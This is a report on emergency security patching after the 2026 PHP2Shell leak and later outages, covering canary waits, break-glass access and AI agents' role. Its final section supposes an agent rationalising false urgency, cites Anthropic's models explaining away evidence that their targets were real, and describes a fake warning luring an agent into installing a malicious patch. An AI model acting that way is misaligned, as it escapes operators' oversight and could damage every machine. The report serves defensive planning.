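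The plan leaked on October 20. At about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online with the wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation moved the release from October 22 to October 21. It did not release the fix immediately because distributors, who package PHP for different operating systems, were not ready, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. That evening, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after the firm deleted it.

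The maintainers had also reserved the right to release the fix early if technical details became public or attacks appeared (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Amazon later said it had recorded an attempted attack on October 17, four days before the fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity soon after the release.

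The feared wave of break-ins did not follow. Whittaker credits the early distribution of fixes and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. In the second week, the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria had seen attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of a real breach, and the publicly available attack programs did not seem to work. Irei asks whether the industry overreacted (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). The outcome doesn't answer that question, because nobody knows how many servers attackers would have taken over if owners had patched more slowly.

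### The outages of November 2026

Three weeks later a series of outages hit large American institutions. Many people suspected a cyberattack. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of one, or of any link between the outages. The table lists the stated causes alongside the evidence that hurried security patches played a part. Most of the stated causes come from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

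| Outage | Stated cause | Evidence of hurried patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, November 11 | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began deploying in the summer | None confirmed; Microsoft did not say what the fix was for |
| Federal Aviation Administration, November 13 | New fibre-optic cabling flooded an older system with data | None confirmed |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | A software bug | A senator's office blames patches; the bank has not |
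| Apple, November 17 | An internal update | None confirmed |
| National Security Agency (NSA), November 17 | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | The director of national intelligence blames patching |

The evidence is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to restart properly, including some at the NSA. The agency itself described the event as maintenance, which is consistent with his account because patching is a kind of maintenance.

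The evidence about the banks is second-hand. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to the "banking outages". *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the same.

Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. Some experts found this plausible, but Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that "no one has fully explained anything" (ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026)). Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its outage, and nobody has shown that an agent made the faulty change in any of the other outages.

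AI's clearer contribution is the number of flaws it finds. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's October 2026 update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to work on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. A company short of time may well have agents do the patching, which would speed up installation but not necessarily improve the tests.

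### How long a patch can wait

A rough calculation shows how much delay is worthwhile. Suppose the online shop has a patch with a 1% chance of being faulty. A faulty patch would cost $10 million if it failed everywhere and $100,000 if it failed in the canary. Each hour of delay carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a break-in that would cost $20 million, so an hour's delay costs $20,000 on average.

Releasing the patch everywhere at once carries an expected loss of 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. With a canary that catches every fault, the expected loss is $1,000, so staging saves $99,000. Dividing by the cost of delay gives the longest wait that pays for itself:

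**longest wait = chance of a fault × (loss everywhere − loss in canary) ÷ loss per hour**

Here that is $99,000 ÷ $20,000, or about five hours. The answer changes quickly once attacks begin:

| Situation | Chance of a faulty patch | Loss per hour of delay | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known attacks | 1% | $20,000 | 5 hours |
| Attacks under way | 1% | $200,000 | 30 minutes |
| Attacks on nearly every exposed server | 1% | $1 million | 6 minutes |
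| Attacks under way, and a patch written in a hurry | 5% | $200,000 | 2.5 hours |

Waiting does more harm in an emergency, but emergency patches also tend to be worse, which justifies testing them for longer.

After five hours, staging is no longer better than no staging. The best wait is usually shorter, because many faults show up early. Suppose attacks are under way and the canary would catch 60% of faulty patches in its first ten minutes. Waiting those ten minutes would cost about $33,000 and save about $59,000. Waiting another 50 minutes would cost $167,000 and save at most $40,000, even if the canary caught every remaining fault. The shop should wait ten minutes and then continue the rollout.

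The loss per hour is the hardest figure to estimate, and it can rise sharply when the patch becomes public. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that some attackers now use AI agents to work out the flaw from the patch. The shop could estimate the hourly loss for a few situations in advance, so that nobody has to do it during an attack.

A temporary defence can provide more time. If a firewall filter stopped nine attacks in ten, the loss per hour would fall from $200,000 to $20,000 and the limit would return to five hours. Before the PHP fix was available, the European Union's emergency response team, CERT-EU, advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider isolating internet-facing applications from public networks. A new filter still needs its own canary, because a temporary defence can also lead to failures. Cloudflare's larger firewall limit was such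 a defence, and the side task it led to broke more than a quarter of the company's traffic.

### A fast route with shorter waves

Normal waves can take days, as at Amazon, so an operator needs a quicker route for emergencies that still has waves. Suppose the shop has to patch PHP on its 1,000 checkout machines, which face the internet, and on 200 warehouse machines, which don't. Attacks are under way. The shop could use this schedule:

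| Step | Machines | Check before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One spare machine without customers | Restart it and complete a test purchase: 2 minutes |
| 2 | 50 checkout machines | 3,000 real payments: about 6 minutes |
| 3 | 250 more checkout machines | 5 minutes with no rise in failures |
| 4 | The other 700 checkout machines | All 1,000 report the new version |
| 5 | The warehouse machines | Normal waves and waiting times |

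Step 1 includes a restart because, by Clayton's account, the NSA's systems failed to come back up. The checkout machines wait 13 minutes in total, which costs at most $43,000 at the rate for active attacks. A program should stop the rollout if failures exceed limits that engineers set beforehand, since waves this short leave little time for a meeting.

After the canary, an emergency patch goes first to the most exposed machines, because they benefit most from it. Sanabria advised patching internet-facing websites first and treating PHP as low risk on devices that untrusted networks can't reach. Ordinary rollouts use a different order: Uber starts with its least critical services and Cloudflare with its free customers. Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 machines face the internet and carry 90% of the risk. Patching those 500 cuts the cost of delay from $20,000 an hour to $2,000, and the other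 9,500 can wait for a proper test.

If the canary fails, the rest of the fleet still has the flaw. The shop therefore needs a backup plan before it starts the rollout, such as a tested filter or a way to close the most exposed pages while engineers repair the patch.

Few patches should qualify for the fast route. If all 1,400 fixes in a monthly update took it, it would become the normal route with weaker tests. Researchers disclosed another PHP flaw two days after the October release, and *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the flaw did not get an emergency patch. PHP was preparing the update on November 19, nearly four weeks after the disclosure, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026).

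The shop could reserve the fast route for exposed machines with flaws that attackers are already exploiting or that someone has shown how to exploit. It should also send the urgent patch by itself, because a fault in any other patch in a bundle would delay it. A congressional official told the Washington Sun that organisations had been trying to push through many patches at once.

### Break-glass access and drills

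Operators also need break-glass access, because engineers can't use a fast route if they can't log in. Cloudflare found that in both of its late-2025 outages, security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems had gone down with the network. It did not say how much of the 21 minutes on December 5 was due to these access problems.

Customers had similar trouble in November. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots. When Turnstile failed, customers who were not already logged in and had no access token could not change their settings to work around the outage.

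Cloudflare used to limit break-glass access to a handful of people and a few tools. It has since listed the tools that staff need to observe, debug and change production, and has built backup ways to authorise people for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts. After small teams had practised, more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering organisation on April 7, 2026. Cloudflare gives no figures for how quickly they regained access, so outsiders can't judge how much time the new methods would save.

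Each additional route for emergency access is another that an attacker could exploit or an agent could find. The shop could keep its emergency credential somewhere no agent can read and have it expire after an hour. Each use should alert the whole team and record every command, and a colleague should review the record the next day. To practise emergency access, the shop could switch off its normal login system on a quiet morning and have an engineer change one harmless setting on one machine.

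Break-glass access should let an engineer get past a broken login system or an absent approver, but it does not have to skip the canary. Cloudflare concluded that being able to change its whole network almost instantly was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". The main exception is when a change has already broken every machine, because a canary may then protect little and any delay prolongs the outage.

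### Whether an agent should declare an emergency

Letting an agent declare an emergency can save time. If an engineer takes 20 minutes to wake up and log in during an attack, the delay costs the shop about $67,000. But a needless release to every machine at once adds $99,000 of avoidable expected loss, so the agent would have to be right fairly often for this to be worthwhile.

An agent deciding whether a change is urgent would be judging from poor information. The leaked PHP notice had the wrong severity score and release time. An attacker could publish a false warning with a link to a malicious "patch", and an agent with emergency powers might install it on every machine. An agent told to release a change quickly could also find reasons to call it urgent, much as Anthropic's models explained away evidence that the systems they attacked were real.

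An AI agent should not hold a break-glass credential, because the credential overrides the separate environments, the cells and the promotion gate. An agent that held one could damage the whole business at any time, even when there was no emergency. Instead, a person should declare the emergency, and an ordinary program should then open the fast route for that one patch and close it afterwards.

An agent can save more time on the work surrounding the patch. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the PHP release, operators had to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived. An agent could do most of this with read-only access. At the shop, it could also call the engineer and begin steps 1 and 2 with its ordinary permissions, since every change starts on a few machines. The engineer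 would have about eight minutes to decide whether to shorten the later waits.

If nobody answers, the patch should stay on its normal schedule while the agent turns on a defence the shop has already approved, such as a filter or a temporary block on the administration pages. The shop should test each defence beforehand on every kind of system it might affect. Cloudflare's staff had used their killswitch safely many times before they applied it to a new type of rule.
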